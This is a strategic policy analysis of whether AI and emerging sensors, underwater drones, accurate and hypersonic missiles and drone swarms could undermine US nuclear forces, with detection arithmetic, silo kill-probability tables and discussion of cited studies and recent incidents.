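Stefanick's paper received its security clearance in February 2024, and AI has improved greatly since then. Sanchez's article is much more recent, but his conclusion about AI also rests on openly published research, and a navy may have better software and far better recordings. How much AI could help depends on how much information present-day sonar processing wastes, which is unknown. If it wastes 10 decibels, AI might recover most of that, and the lower rows of the tables would become relevant. If processing is already within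 2 or 3 decibels of the physical limit, even a perfect program could add little, because the recordings do not contain enough of the submarine's sound.

### Active sonar

Making a submarine quieter does not protect it from active sonar, which has become more important as passive detection has become harder. But active sonar's sound weakens on the way to the submarine and again on the way back. If the sound spreads in all directions, doubling the range requires a 12-decibel improvement, compared with 6 for passive sonar. Stefanick gives ranges of 3.5 to 5 kilometres for one type of active sonar in the Yellow Sea, though low-frequency sonars can reach further.

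The pulse also warns the submarine. It is much stronger at the hull than its echo is at the receiver, so the crew can usually hear the sonar from well beyond its detection range and turn away. An attacker can make evasion harder by placing silent receivers far from the source, since the submarine's crew will not know where they are. Such a system suits a strait or a coastal sea, but covering tens of millions of square kilometres would require a great many loud sources, all of which the US Navy could locate.

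AI could help active sonar distinguish a submarine's echo from those of rocks and fish. The sound would still weaken both on its way to the submarine and on its way back, and the submarine's crew could still detect the pulse.

### Magnetic and quantum sensors

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Patrol aircraft have long carried magnetic detectors, mainly to confirm sonar contacts, because the distortion is detectable only within about 1,000 metres. Quantum magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields using atoms or other quantum systems, could be far more sensitive.

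*Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* (Coy, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at MIT, explains why the extra sensitivity adds so little range. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor ten times as sensitive has only 2.15 times the range (2.15 cubed is about 10). Increasing the range from 1 kilometre to the 6 kilometres that some enthusiasts claim for quantum sensors would take a 216-fold improvement in sensitivity.

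David Stupples of City St George's, a London university, expects quantum magnetometers to become more sensitive by orders of magnitude, and a thousandfold gain would in theory extend their detection range to 10 kilometres. But Coy argues that sensitivity is not the only limit. A more sensitive magnetometer also picks up more of the natural variation in the magnetic field. AI might help determine whether a small change comes from a submarine or from the environment, but it would have more harmless disturbances to rule out.

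The size of the search area is also a problem. An aircraft flying at 400 kilometres an hour with a sensor range of 2.15 kilometres on either side sweeps about 1,700 square kilometres an hour. It would need about two years of continuous flying to cover 30 million square kilometres once. A hundred aircraft could do it in about a week, but they would have to fly low over two oceans, where US forces could easily see them, and the submarines would keep moving.

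A submarine's electric and gravitational fields are even less useful for finding it. The electric field disappears into natural noise within tens of metres, and instruments that map gravity from ships and aircraft have a resolution of 1 to 10 kilometres, too coarse to show a vessel about 170 metres long.

### Radar and lasers from above

Satellites can cross an ocean in minutes, so a reliable way to detect submarines from orbit would remove much of the difficulty of searching for them. Radar cannot penetrate seawater, but it might detect a submarine's effect on the surface. A moving submarine leaves a turbulent wake and creates waves below the surface, where warmer water lies over colder water. Some of this disturbance can reach the surface and change its pattern of ripples. Synthetic aperture radar, which combines many echoes into one sharp image, can record such patterns. Stupples considers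 it one of the technologies that will make quiet submarines harder to hide.

Radar can pick up the surface waves of a fast, shallow submarine, an effect that American and Soviet scientists studied intensively from the 1970s, but missile submarines on patrol are slow and deep. In 2017 two Chinese researchers simulated radar images of submarine wakes, and Stefanick quotes their finding that the chance of detection "decreases dramatically" when the submarine is slower or deeper, or when the wind is high. It also falls when the radar's distance is large relative to its speed, as on a satellite, because the sea surface moves while the radar is building up the image.

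Image-recognition software could search for patterns too faint for people to notice. To train it, an adversary would need many images of the sea, and would need to know whether a deep, slow submarine was present in each. It could make these images using its own submarines. But if wind and waves have already erased the pattern, training cannot recover it, and a more sensitive program will flag more of the ocean's natural ripples. No published evidence shows that radar can find deep, slow submarines reliably and with few false alarms.

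Lidar, the optical equivalent of radar, can probe below the surface by firing laser pulses into the water and measuring the light that comes back. CSIS's *Non-acoustic submarine detection* (2019) puts lidar's limit at a depth of about 200 metres and says that some people expect it to reach 500. Chinese scientists have worked towards 500 metres and described a planned research satellite called Guanlan as a step towards a "transparent ocean".

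Water absorbs and scatters laser light on the way down and back up, so each pulse has to be powerful. Stefanick estimates that a satellite moving at 7 kilometres a second would need about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine three times in one pass. At one joule per pulse, the laser would put out 2 kilowatts, about a fifth as much as the weakest laser weapons. Five joules per pulse would approach the limit of eye safety for anyone below.

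Coverage is an even bigger obstacle. If the beam lights a strip 10 metres wide, the satellite scans about 6,000 square kilometres a day. At that rate, a single beam would take nearly 14 years to scan 30 million square kilometres. Thousands of beams could shorten that to days, but they could not penetrate cloud, which covers 50 to 80 percent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, for example. Anything else about 10 metres across, such as a whale, would produce a false contact.

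In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, from an earlier seminar, Sanchez argues that quantum and advanced acoustic sensors do not address what limits detection now, and that space-based sensors and lidar would do so only after advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future. AI could bring some of those advances forward by speeding up sensor research.

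### The Chinese 5 percent study

In August 2025 a team led by Meng Hao at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute published a study that seems to contradict all this. *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*, Chen's report in the South China Morning Post, describes an AI system that combines data from radar, underwater sensors and helicopter-dropped sonar buoys with measurements of water temperature and salinity to build a live picture of the sea and choose where to search next.

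In computer simulations, rather than trials at sea, the system located and tracked the submarine in about 95 percent of cases, even when it zigzagged, lay still or released decoys, according to heise's *Only 5 percent chance of escape*.

The meaning of the simulation's 5 percent survival rate depends on how the hunt began. Chen reports that only one submarine in 20 would escape detection and attack. Heise reports that the chance of survival falls to 5 percent once the AI has located the submarine, which would leave out the hardest part of the search. Heise, DW and RUSI do not give the area simulated or say whether the hunters already knew the submarine's rough position.

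A helicopter crew that knows where a slow submarine was an hour ago has to search only about 310 square kilometres, while a crew with no such information about a US missile submarine has to search an area nearly 100,000 times as large. In the earlier example, ten searchers had a 12 percent chance of finding a particular submarine during its patrol. If they then had a 95 percent chance of following it successfully, their overall chance of finding and following it would be 11 percent.

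RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* (2025), by Kaushal and the naval officer Edward Black, notes that the simulation relied on several layers of linked active and passive sensors and presumably on detailed data about the target's sound. They think the simulation applies mainly to waters that China already controls and to narrow passages. In DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025), Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College said that a fully integrated system was an interesting goal but currently seemed optimistic.

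Within those limits the study is plausible, and China is building the sensors. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), testimony to a commission of the US Congress, describes the country's undersea build-up as arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. Asia Times describes a five-layer network of satellites, uncrewed boats, underwater gliders, seabed sensors and a data centre. Erickson (2026) told the same commission that China's ability to hunt submarines is improving inside the First Island Chain, the line of islands running from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines, but remains much more limited beyond it. Better detection inside the chain is a serious problem for US attack submarines, which would have to fight there in a war over Taiwan, but missile submarines have little reason to enter because their missiles have a long range.

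### The forecast of transparent oceans

The strongest disagreement with Sanchez and Stefanick is over the longer term. In *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 report from the Australian National University, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues judge that by the 2050s sensors will probably cover the oceans finely enough to detect large objects such as submarines. Under some assumptions, they consider this very probable.

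Bradbury and colleagues began with a workshop in May 2019. The group listed developments that would affect the answer, such as better underwater communication, better autonomous vehicles and the ability to connect everything into one system. Each question started at a probability of 50 percent because there was no prior information. The experts then judged how strongly one development would make another more likely, and a program called Intelfuze combined their judgements. "Likely" meant about 75 percent. Progress in hiding submarines lowered the final answer only from "very likely" to "likely".

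The method makes the experts' reasoning easy to inspect, but the answer is still a combination of opinions. The experts did not calculate how far away a given sensor could detect a submarine or how many sensors an ocean would need. Their model relies heavily on the arrival of a "dense, adaptive sensing mesh", which would make the oceans transparent almost by definition. The question was also about detection, whereas a disarming strike requires tracking every submarine at once.

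Even so, Bradbury and colleagues have two good arguments. Western navies escaped detection during the Cold War mostly by making their submarines quieter, which offers no protection against sensors that do not rely on sound. A forecast for the 2050s also has to allow for unpredictable discoveries. Bradbury and colleagues say that science cannot be forecast in detail more than about a decade ahead, which weakens confident predictions on either side.

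Stupples expects the oceans to become transparent much sooner, in the mid-2030s, and compares the change to what radar did for the skies. The comparison is weak because radio waves pass through air but not through seawater. His better argument is that AI will combine many kinds of data into one picture. Fetter and Sankaran also warn that several technologies together could make it possible to track submarines persistently.

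Two kinds of sensor can together do what neither could do alone. If a seabed array placed a submarine within 97 kilometres, for example, ten aircraft with the improved magnetic detectors described above could sweep that circle in less than two hours, at best, before the submarine had gone far. But the aircraft are useful only after the array has detected something, so the combination doesn't help if the submarine is too quiet for the array.

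Finding a submarine in the open ocean in the first place therefore still depends mostly on sound, and on how many places an attacker can listen from. More listening posts would help the search as much as better software, and the cheapest way to get tens of thousands of them may be to put microphones on underwater drones.

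## Can underwater drones follow missile submarines?

An underwater drone, or uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV), either takes orders from an operator or runs on its own software. An enemy could spread thousands of drones across the ocean to search for missile submarines, or station some outside the submarine bases to detect each submarine as it leaves and follow it. Searching takes many drones, but they can be slow because they can drift and wait for a submarine to pass. Following a submarine from port avoids the search, but the drone has to keep up with a nuclear-powered vessel for weeks.

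US attack submarines followed Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, as saying "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were." The American submarines were much quieter than the Soviet ones and could match their speed while staying hidden. A drone following a US missile submarine would probably have neither advantage.

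### Operating without a radio link

Seawater blocks radio, so a submerged drone can't receive orders from shore or satellite navigation signals. It has to estimate its position from its own speed and heading, and the error grows as it travels. If the error is 0.5 percent of the distance covered, the estimate will be off by about 14 kilometres after 2,800 kilometres. An error that size hardly affects the drone's ability to follow a submarine, but it makes the position it reports much less useful for targeting. The drone can surface for a satellite fix, at the risk of losing the submarine.

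Sound is the main way to send a message more than a short distance underwater. It takes about seven seconds to travel 10 kilometres and carries little data, and the submarine being followed may hear it. *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Bruce Jones of Brookings, a Washington think tank, on the "basic problems of physics" that limit communication with a distant drone.

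The drone's software therefore has to do the work of a submarine's crew. It must cope with reefs, fishing nets and changing currents, and judge whether the faint hum ahead still comes from the same submarine. Passive sonar gives only the direction of a sound. To work out the distance, a lone drone must manoeuvre and compare directions from several places, and over a long pursuit it would need to be faster than its target. Several drones could compare directions with each other, but they would have to exchange messages that might give them away.

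Stefanick expects autonomy good enough for long missions to develop slowly, although the lack of it is the limit that better software is most likely to remove. Running the software also takes energy. A 100-watt computer uses about 185 kilowatt-hours over a 77-day patrol, which is more than the standard battery holds on Proteus, a US drone nearly 8 metres long.

### Keeping up for 77 days

Water resistance rises with roughly the square of speed, so a drone that doubles its speed needs about four times as much energy per kilometre. According to Stefanick, researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated that Proteus, with a more advanced hydrogen-based power system, could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, but only 560 kilometres at 19. At the higher speed, it would run out of energy in about 29 hours.

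A missile submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour covers about 18,500 kilometres in a 77-day patrol. The table compares that distance with the Proteus calculation and with the ranges Horowitz lists for three large drones. It assumes that each drone starts beside the submarine and can travel its full range at 10 kilometres an hour.

| Drone | Range | Time it could follow | Share of the patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
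| Ghost Shark (Australia) | 1,600 km | 7 days | 9% |
| Proteus with hydrogen power (calculated) | 2,780 km | 12 days | 15% |
| Orca (United States) | 12,000 km | 50 days | 65% |
| China's largest type | 18,500 km | 77 days | 100% |

On paper, China's largest drone could follow a submarine for an entire patrol, but a round trip to Bangor, roughly 9,000 kilometres from the Chinese coast, would use nearly all of its range. If China were willing to lose the drone, a one-way trip would leave about 9,500 kilometres of range, enough to follow a submarine for 40 days. A mother ship could instead carry the drone there. O'Connor reports that satellite images show a large ship under construction in Shanghai that analysts believe could launch and recover drones.

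Speed is another difficulty. Brixey Williams (2016) wrote that a submarine-hunting drone would need a speed above about 25 knots (46 kilometres an hour) to outpace submarines. Horowitz gives 37 kilometres an hour as the claimed speed of China's largest type, 15 for Orca and 13 for Ghost Shark. A submarine that speeds up to escape makes more noise, but so does the drone chasing it, and the drone quickly drains its energy.

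Noise may be a harder problem than range. A drone's own machinery interferes with its sonar. Engineers can quieten the machinery, but this usually makes the drone larger, which increases drag and shortens its range. Diesel engines can carry a drone a long way, but other vessels can hear them. A small nuclear reactor would solve the energy problem, and Russia already has a nuclear-powered drone, Poseidon, though it is a nuclear-armed torpedo. Stefanick argues that a reactor-driven drone meant to follow submarines would need all the quietening of a modern attack submarine, and would cost nearly as much without being as capable.

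### Chinese and American programmes

Horowitz told the congressional commission that no other country is developing undersea drones on China's scale or at its speed. China began investing systematically in the early 2010s, and by 2019 it had 159 research projects at more than 40 universities. Its two largest designs are each about 40 metres long, more than a third the length of a Chinese nuclear attack submarine. China was testing both in the South China Sea in autumn 2025. The smaller AJX-002, which appeared in a Beijing parade that September, is about 18 metres long and probably has a range of at least 1,850 kilometres. Another type, the UUV-300, can fire torpedoes but has a claimed range of only 834 kilometres.

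The evidence about the Chinese drones is mostly parade sightings and exhibition claims. Horowitz calls his conclusions tentative, and Jones told O'Connor that there is no real way to know whether the drones are operational or "a form of misdirection".

The drones are part of Transparent Oceans, China's plan for a five-layer sensor network from the seabed to space. As Horowitz describes it, relay buoys would switch between satellite, mobile-phone and acoustic links, and AI software that Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain" would combine the data. Much of this is still at the research and prototype stage, but the seabed part is further along. Stefanick cites Chinese state media reports from 2017 of a plan to spend about $300 million over five years to complete a surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Horowitz thinks a fully transparent ocean is unlikely because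 it is difficult to communicate underwater.

The United States is behind in large underwater drones. O'Connor reports that in July 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that repeated setbacks had delayed Boeing's Orca by around five years. Manta Ray, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, should be ready for operations in about a decade. In March the Pentagon chose Anduril to build another very large drone. Jones said the United States now has no major operational programme for large underwater drones, although that could change quickly.

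The delays do little direct harm to the survivability of US submarines, which do not depend on Orca. But they are evidence that such drones are hard to build, even for an experienced navy. China may have solved the same problems faster, or may be willing to put less reliable machines to sea, as Horowitz suggests.

### Large numbers in the open ocean

Suppose an attacker scatters 10,000 drifting drones over the 30 million square kilometres used in the earlier examples, and each can hear a missile submarine 10 kilometres away. Together they cover about 10 percent of the area at any moment, and a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour passes within range of one about every 15 hours. That would be a serious threat, because the submarine can get only 150 kilometres away between contacts.

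The assumed hearing range is generous for a small drone, which has no room for a long array of microphones. If the range is 1 kilometre, the drones cover only 0.1 percent of the area and a submarine comes within range of one about every six days. Gates (2016) made a similar objection in *Is the SSBN Deterrent Vulnerable to Autonomous Drones?*, arguing that few of the sensors on such drones could detect a deeply submerged submarine. If each drone also raises one false alarm a day, the attacker has to separate 10,000 false contacts from about 13 real ones daily, even with the longer hearing range.

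An attacker could try to have drones follow a submarine in relay, each taking over when the last runs low on energy. The attacker wouldn't know where the submarine was going, so replacements would have to be waiting everywhere it might go. Stefanick assumes that a drone can call for a replacement from 10 kilometres away, which he considers a high estimate. Covering 10 million square kilometres at that spacing would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair.

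The number of drones needed depends mostly on how far they can send a message. With a range of 100 kilometres, 1,000 drones would be enough, but they would need a much louder signal, which the submarine could hear. Drones with enough energy to follow a submarine for its whole patrol wouldn't need a relay, so a quiet version of China's largest type of drone would weaken this part of Stefanick's argument.

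*AI below the waterline* (2026), a Brookings report by Jones and David Victor, makes the general case against underwater networks. It concludes that physics, "for now", keeps the seas far from transparent. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), they argue that physics sharply limits "kill webs", networks of devices that use AI to find and attack targets together, so the advantage underwater will depend on stealth rather than connectivity. This is a strong objection to a mass search, which is useless unless the drones can report what they find. It applies less to a single drone that follows a submarine from port, because the drone can stay silent for most of the patrol.

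### Waiting outside the bases

Covering the exits from two bases takes far fewer drones than covering an ocean. A semicircle 200 kilometres from a base on an open coast is about 630 kilometres long. A single line of about 32 drones could cover it if each could hear a submarine 10 kilometres away, or about 315 if each could hear one only 1 kilometre away. Hudson Institute's *Sustaining the Undersea Advantage* recommends that the US Navy hunt other countries' submarines in the same way, by concentrating uncrewed systems at choke points and in the opponent's home waters.

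It is therefore plausible that cheap drones could detect submarines at the exits, but following them afterwards is much harder. Suppose drones pick up every US submarine that leaves port, and each drone then has a 2 percent chance per day of losing its target for good. If eight submarines are at sea, spread evenly through their 77-day patrols, they have been out for a combined 308 days. The chance that the drones are still following all eight is 0.98³⁰⁸, or about 0.2 percent, and on average they would still be following only about four. For a 90 percent chance of still following all eight, a drone could lose its target only about once in eight years of continuous following.

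A tracking device attached to the submarine's hull would remove the need to follow it. But Stefanick points out that the US Navy could also detect any signal strong enough for the attacker to pick up, and that it can inspect its submarines' hulls in port.

The attacker also has to keep its drones hidden close to the American coast, where the defender can use loud active sonar, seabed sensors connected to shore by cable, ships and aircraft, and can replace whatever breaks. Stefanick describes this as two competing searches. If US patrols take an average of 10 days to find a waiting drone, and a submarine takes an average of 20 days to pass it, the patrols find the drone first two times in three. Doubling the patrols' detection rate raises that to four in five.

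Sending more drones improves the chance that some remain undiscovered. But finding even one would alert the Navy, which could then search for the others and delay submarine departures. A drone able to follow a submarine for weeks is also unlikely to be cheap, so sending many would probably be expensive.

A drone following a submarine remains vulnerable because the submarine can lead it past friendly sensors, a practice Cold War analysts called "delousing". The defenders know where the drone will be, so they hardly have to search. In 1972 the CIA judged that the Soviet Navy probably regarded following Western missile submarines as "risky and unworkable", partly for this reason.

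A recent wargame gives some evidence that defenders have the advantage near home. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes a two-day exercise about a war over Taiwan, in which the US side used AI-controlled drones with ranges of more than 1,000 kilometres. In the narrow, shallow Taiwan Strait, the Chinese side destroyed the drones faster than replacements could arrive. The drones did better in the more open Luzon Strait, where they helped to sink Chinese warships. The organisers decided these outcomes by expert judgement, so the game is weaker evidence than a sea trial. In September 2026, Iran claimed that it had captured two US underwater drones in the Strait of Hormuz.

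Baker (2024), in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, takes the opposite view and treats it as certain that drones will eventually be able to track US missile submarines. Baker acknowledges that drones still need better sonar and energy storage, but expects them to improve faster than crewed submarines. Small, slow drones are hard to hear, and a missile submarine that used active sonar to look for them would reveal its own position. This is a good argument about the open ocean, where the submarine is alone, but near its base other vessels can search for drones. The Navy's best chance to get rid of a follower is therefore in the first days of a patrol.

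It is unclear how fully the United States uses this advantage. Armed vessels already escort its missile submarines between port and the place where they dive. Stefanick says the Navy otherwise relies mainly on the ocean being too large to search, and assigns few other forces to protecting the submarines. He suggests that it could station its own drones and sensors around the bases, though this would require "a significant cultural shift" in how the Navy thinks about protecting the submarines.

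## Can new weapons destroy forces at known locations before they are used?

An attacker has to search for a submarine at sea, but not for a silo, a bomber base or a submarine in port. To destroy these, it needs weapons that land close enough and arrive before the United States can launch its missiles, get its bombers into the air or send its submarines to sea.

### The arithmetic of a silo attack

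The standard formula gives the chance that one warhead destroys one silo:

Chance of destruction = reliability × [1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ median miss distance)²)]

- **Lethal radius** is the greatest distance at which the explosion still destroys the silo.
- **Median miss distance** is the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land.
- **Reliability** is the chance that the missile and its warhead work.

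In *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, Snyder (2024) derives the part in square brackets by assuming that the landing points scatter around the silo in a bell-shaped pattern.

If a warhead's lethal radius and median miss distance are both 200 metres, a working warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying a silo. Halving the miss distance to 100 metres raises the chance to 94 percent. If only 80 percent of the attacking missiles work, the overall chance is 75 percent. A silo attacked by two warheads then has about a 6 percent chance (0.25²) of surviving, so an attack on all 400 US missiles would leave about 25.

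| Median miss distance | Chance for a working warhead | Chance with 80% reliability | Missiles left out of 400, two warheads per silo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 16% | 13% | 305 |
| 200 m | 50% | 40% | 144 |
| 100 m | 94% | 75% | 25 |
| 50 m | Almost 100% | 80% | 16 |

Improving accuracy has diminishing returns. Going from 100 to 50 metres destroys only nine more of the targeted missiles, because by then most of the attacker's failures come from its own missiles malfunctioning. Raising reliability from 80 to 90 percent at 100 metres would help more, leaving about 10 targeted missiles intact.

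Accuracy matters more than explosive power. Against a hard target, the lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so halving the miss distance has the same effect as increasing the yield eightfold.

Lieber and Press base much of their case on this change. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), they estimate that a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. If yield and reliability stayed the same, the formula implies that the miss distance fell by about four-fifths. With two warheads aimed at each of 200 silos, about 166 silos would have survived in 1985 and about two in 2017.

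Those figures are for American weapons, but Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, say that the technology behind those weapons is widely available and within reach of Russia and China. Snyder calculates that an 800-kiloton warhead on Russia's SS-18 missile, with a median miss of 120 metres, would have a 99 percent chance of destroying a US silo if it worked. If 80 percent of the warheads worked, firing two at each silo would leave about 17 US missiles. It isn't publicly known whether Russian missiles are that accurate today, and Snyder thinks Chinese accuracy is very unlikely to approach the American level. China has only enough warheads to fire one at each silo. If each had a 75 percent chance of destroying its target, about 100 US missiles would survive.

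### Why the real result could differ

The United States had a similar worry during the Cold War. In 1977 the Soviet Union began testing a much more accurate guidance system, and simple calculations suggested that its missiles could soon destroy most US silos. Bunn and Tsipis, writing at the time, say this "window of vulnerability" became the main justification for new American missiles, but they argue that the simple calculations neglect large uncertainties. Snyder writes that analysts later found the estimates of Soviet missile capabilities to be exaggerated, and that the United States mostly settled the debate by leaving its silos as they were.

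All the warheads might miss in the same direction, for example because of small errors in the gravity maps for a route that no missile has ever flown. If a shared error of 100 metres is added to the ordinary scatter in the 100-metre example, a working warhead's chance of destroying its silo falls from 94 to 81 percent, and about 50 missiles survive instead of 25. The first warhead to explode at a silo could also destroy the second or throw it off course. An attacker cannot measure either effect without a full rehearsal.

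These uncertainties might discourage a leader who needs to destroy every silo. They are less comforting to the defender, because even in the case that is pessimistic for the attacker, only one missile in eight would survive.

### What AI adds to guidance

AI can do little to improve a ballistic missile aimed at a silo, because the silo's coordinates are public and the missile doesn't need to recognise its target. Fetter and Sankaran point out that today's ballistic missile warheads also cannot manoeuvre after the missile releases them, about 10 minutes after launch. Their accuracy depends mainly on motion sensors, gravity maps and how predictably they fall through the atmosphere.

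AI could help engineers improve all of these and find the faults that make missiles fail. By the arithmetic above, finding faults would be more valuable to an attacker that already has accurate missiles. But such gains come slowly, through design, testing and maintenance, and would let the attacker destroy only a few of the last remaining missiles.

A warhead that can steer during its descent could make more use of sophisticated software. The United States was already putting steerable warheads on its Pershing II missile in the mid-1980s, which made the missile accurate enough to use a smaller nuclear charge.

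Guidance software matters more for cruise missiles, which steer all the way to their targets. Some can navigate without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored maps. Cruise missiles did this long before modern machine learning, but better image recognition could make it work in more conditions.

Snyder's most surprising result is that cruise missiles with conventional explosives could destroy US silos. With a median miss of 3 metres, the larger of two American types would have about a 98 percent chance of destroying a silo, and the smaller about 74 percent. Snyder calculates that a near miss would be enough, whereas Lieber and Press had argued that conventional weapons must score a direct hit, which jamming, air defences or bad weather could easily prevent. They noted that the most powerful conventional bomb has a yield equivalent to 3–5 tons of TNT, compared with about 300 tons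 for the smallest US nuclear option. Under less favourable assumptions, including a median miss of 4 metres, Snyder's estimate for the larger missile drops to 59 percent.

Snyder doubts that Russia or China has enough suitable missiles to threaten the whole US silo force, though he expects them to acquire enough eventually. These missiles are also slow. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that cruise missiles launched from aircraft or submarines would take hours to reach strategic targets inside Russia or China. An attack on hundreds of US silos would require a very large number of missiles, and the United States would probably detect some on the way.

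Weapons designers have plenty of time to work on these problems. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a Washington think tank, noted that the Minuteman III's replacement might serve until 2075, and expected a threat to silo-based missiles to emerge well before then.

### Launching before the warheads land

Launch on warning is the main answer to accurate missiles, because the attacker would spend its warheads on empty silos.

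The option provides some protection even if the United States might not use it. Suppose an attacker expects 25 missiles to survive but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the President will launch all 400 in time. The average number of missiles it faces rises from 25 to more than 60, and it has to accept a one-in-ten chance of facing all 400.

According to Fetter and Sankaran, satellites first detect the heat of the missile launches, and radars then detect the warheads. Current US doctrine requires both detections before the President can order a launch, because one kind of sensor might be wrong and the two work on different physical principles. To get every ICBM out in time, the President must give the order at least nine minutes before the first warhead lands. In their example of a Russian ballistic missile attack on the silos around Minot in North Dakota, that deadline comes 14 minutes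 after the radar confirmation. In practice the President would have less time to decide, since officers would first have to assess the warning and brief him.

Launching on warning would require the President to decide within minutes whether to fire nuclear weapons, based on sensor data alone. Nobody can recall an ICBM after launch, so a launch based on a false alarm would begin a nuclear war. If the President waited instead, the United States would lose about 375 missiles with one warhead each in the example above, or about a fifth of its deployed warheads. It could still retaliate after that loss as long as its submarines at sea were safe. If they became vulnerable, the pressure to launch on warning would be much greater.

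### Hypersonic weapons

A hypersonic glide vehicle starts on a rocket, like an ordinary warhead, but soon re-enters the atmosphere and glides to its target at more than five times the speed of sound. The name suggests that it is much faster than older weapons, and General John Hyten, then commander of US nuclear forces, told the Senate in 2019 that it might arrive in half the time of a ballistic missile. Fetter and Sankaran's figures show a much smaller difference:

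| Distance | Ballistic missile, normal path | Glide vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 km | 25 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 8,500 km | 31 minutes | 28 minutes |

A ballistic missile on a lower, flatter path would arrive two to four minutes before the glide vehicle, and countries have had missiles that can fly this way for 60 years.

The larger effect is on radar warning. A glide vehicle flies at an altitude of only 40 to 50 kilometres, so it stays below a ground radar's horizon for longer than a ballistic warhead does. In the Minot example, the radar detects it nine minutes later and it arrives three minutes earlier. This cuts the President's time to decide after radar confirmation from 14 minutes to two, even on the route most favourable to the radar.

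Fetter and Sankaran do not think this makes the silos less survivable. Russia or China would need hundreds of these weapons with intercontinental range to threaten most of the silos. The United States could also drop the requirement for radar and rely instead on two satellite signals, the heat of the launch and the heat of the vehicle as it rubs against the air. This would restore most of the lost time but weaken the safeguard, because both signals would come from infrared sensors and an error in handling infrared data might affect both.

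Glide vehicles can also change course over long distances, so the defender may not know their targets until late in the flight. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that this uncertainty might lead a government to mistake a limited attack for one on its leaders and overreact, or might give it a reason to wait.

### Missiles fired from nearby submarines

A missile from a submarine near the coast cuts warning time more than a glide vehicle does. A simple ballistic calculation gives a flight time of roughly 12 minutes for a missile fired from 2,000 kilometres away. If the launch order for the ICBMs must be given nine minutes before impact, about three minutes remain to detect the attack, confirm it and decide.

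During the Cold War, strategists pointed out that silos and bombers protect each other from being destroyed before use. An attacker might use submarine missiles with a 12-minute flight against the bomber bases and ICBMs with a 30-minute flight against the silos. If it launches them together, the bomber bases are hit 18 minutes before the silos, which gives the President proof of an attack and time to launch the US ICBMs. If it delays the submarine missiles so that both arrive at once, the bomber crews get up to 30 minutes' warning.

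The argument is weaker today for two reasons. US bombers no longer stand loaded and ready, so 30 minutes' warning in ordinary times would save few of them. Submarine missiles accurate enough to destroy silos would also let an attacker hit silos and bombers with little warning, so the increase Lieber and Press estimate, from 9 to 90 percent, matters a great deal. Their estimate is for US Navy missiles, though. An enemy would need several hundred accurate warheads on submarines close to the United States, and the silos are far inland, in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming, as Kroenig (2018) describes in *The Case for the US ICBM Force*.

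### Operation Spider's Web

Bombers on the ground are much easier to destroy than silos. A B-52 has no armour and is often parked in the open, so a small explosive charge can put it out of service for months.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked five Russian air bases with small drones. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is about 4,300 kilometres from Ukraine. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that the drones took off from civilian trucks parked near the bases. The trucks had carried the drones past most of Russia's air defences, and the short flight gave the bases almost no warning. Ukraine had spent about a year and a half preparing the operation.

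People did much of the flying in the attack, which Shaw and colleagues present as an example of what swarms of autonomous devices can do. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine used 117 drones, each with its own operator. Ukraine's security service said that the drones combined human control with AI, and that some continued along a planned route under software control after losing their signal. Ukraine has an interest in making its technology sound advanced, and outsiders cannot check how many drones flew under software control.

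Greater autonomy would still help someone planning a similar attack. A drone that can recognise a parked aircraft doesn't need a radio link, so jamming won't stop it, and the attacker doesn't need a pilot for each drone. Recognising bombers is also far easier than recognising mobile missile launchers, because there are plenty of photographs of bombers to train on and few similar objects at an airfield.

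The two sides and outside observers disagreed about the damage:

- Ukraine's security service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft.
- US officials told Reuters that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about 10.
- Russia's defence ministry acknowledged only that several aircraft had caught fire at two of the bases.

Part of the gap comes from counting damaged aircraft together with destroyed ones. Even if Ukraine's count is right, Russia kept its silos, mobile missiles and submarines, so its ability to retaliate was hardly affected. A similarly successful attack on US bombers would also fall far short of disarming the United States, because bombers account for about 300 of its 1,770 deployed warheads.

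### Drones over American bases

Unidentified drones have repeatedly flown over US bases, including one that houses nuclear bombers. Barksdale, a B-52 base in Louisiana, ordered people to take shelter on the morning of 9 March 2026 after someone reported a drone overhead. The flights continued for nearly a week, according to a confidential briefing obtained by ABC News. In its *FACT CHECK*, Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bomber and ICBM forces, confirmed several incursions but called some of the reporting inaccurate and incomplete. It said operations had continued and a federal investigation was under way.

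Drones have also flown over other military sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drones Incursions Over B-52 Base Spark Concern* reports that US forces defeated small drones over another "strategic U.S. installation" at the start of the war with Iran on 28 February. *US forces respond to unauthorized drone activity at RAF Lakenheath* (Stassis 2026) reports that security forces responded in November to drones over RAF Lakenheath, a base in England used by US fighter jets.

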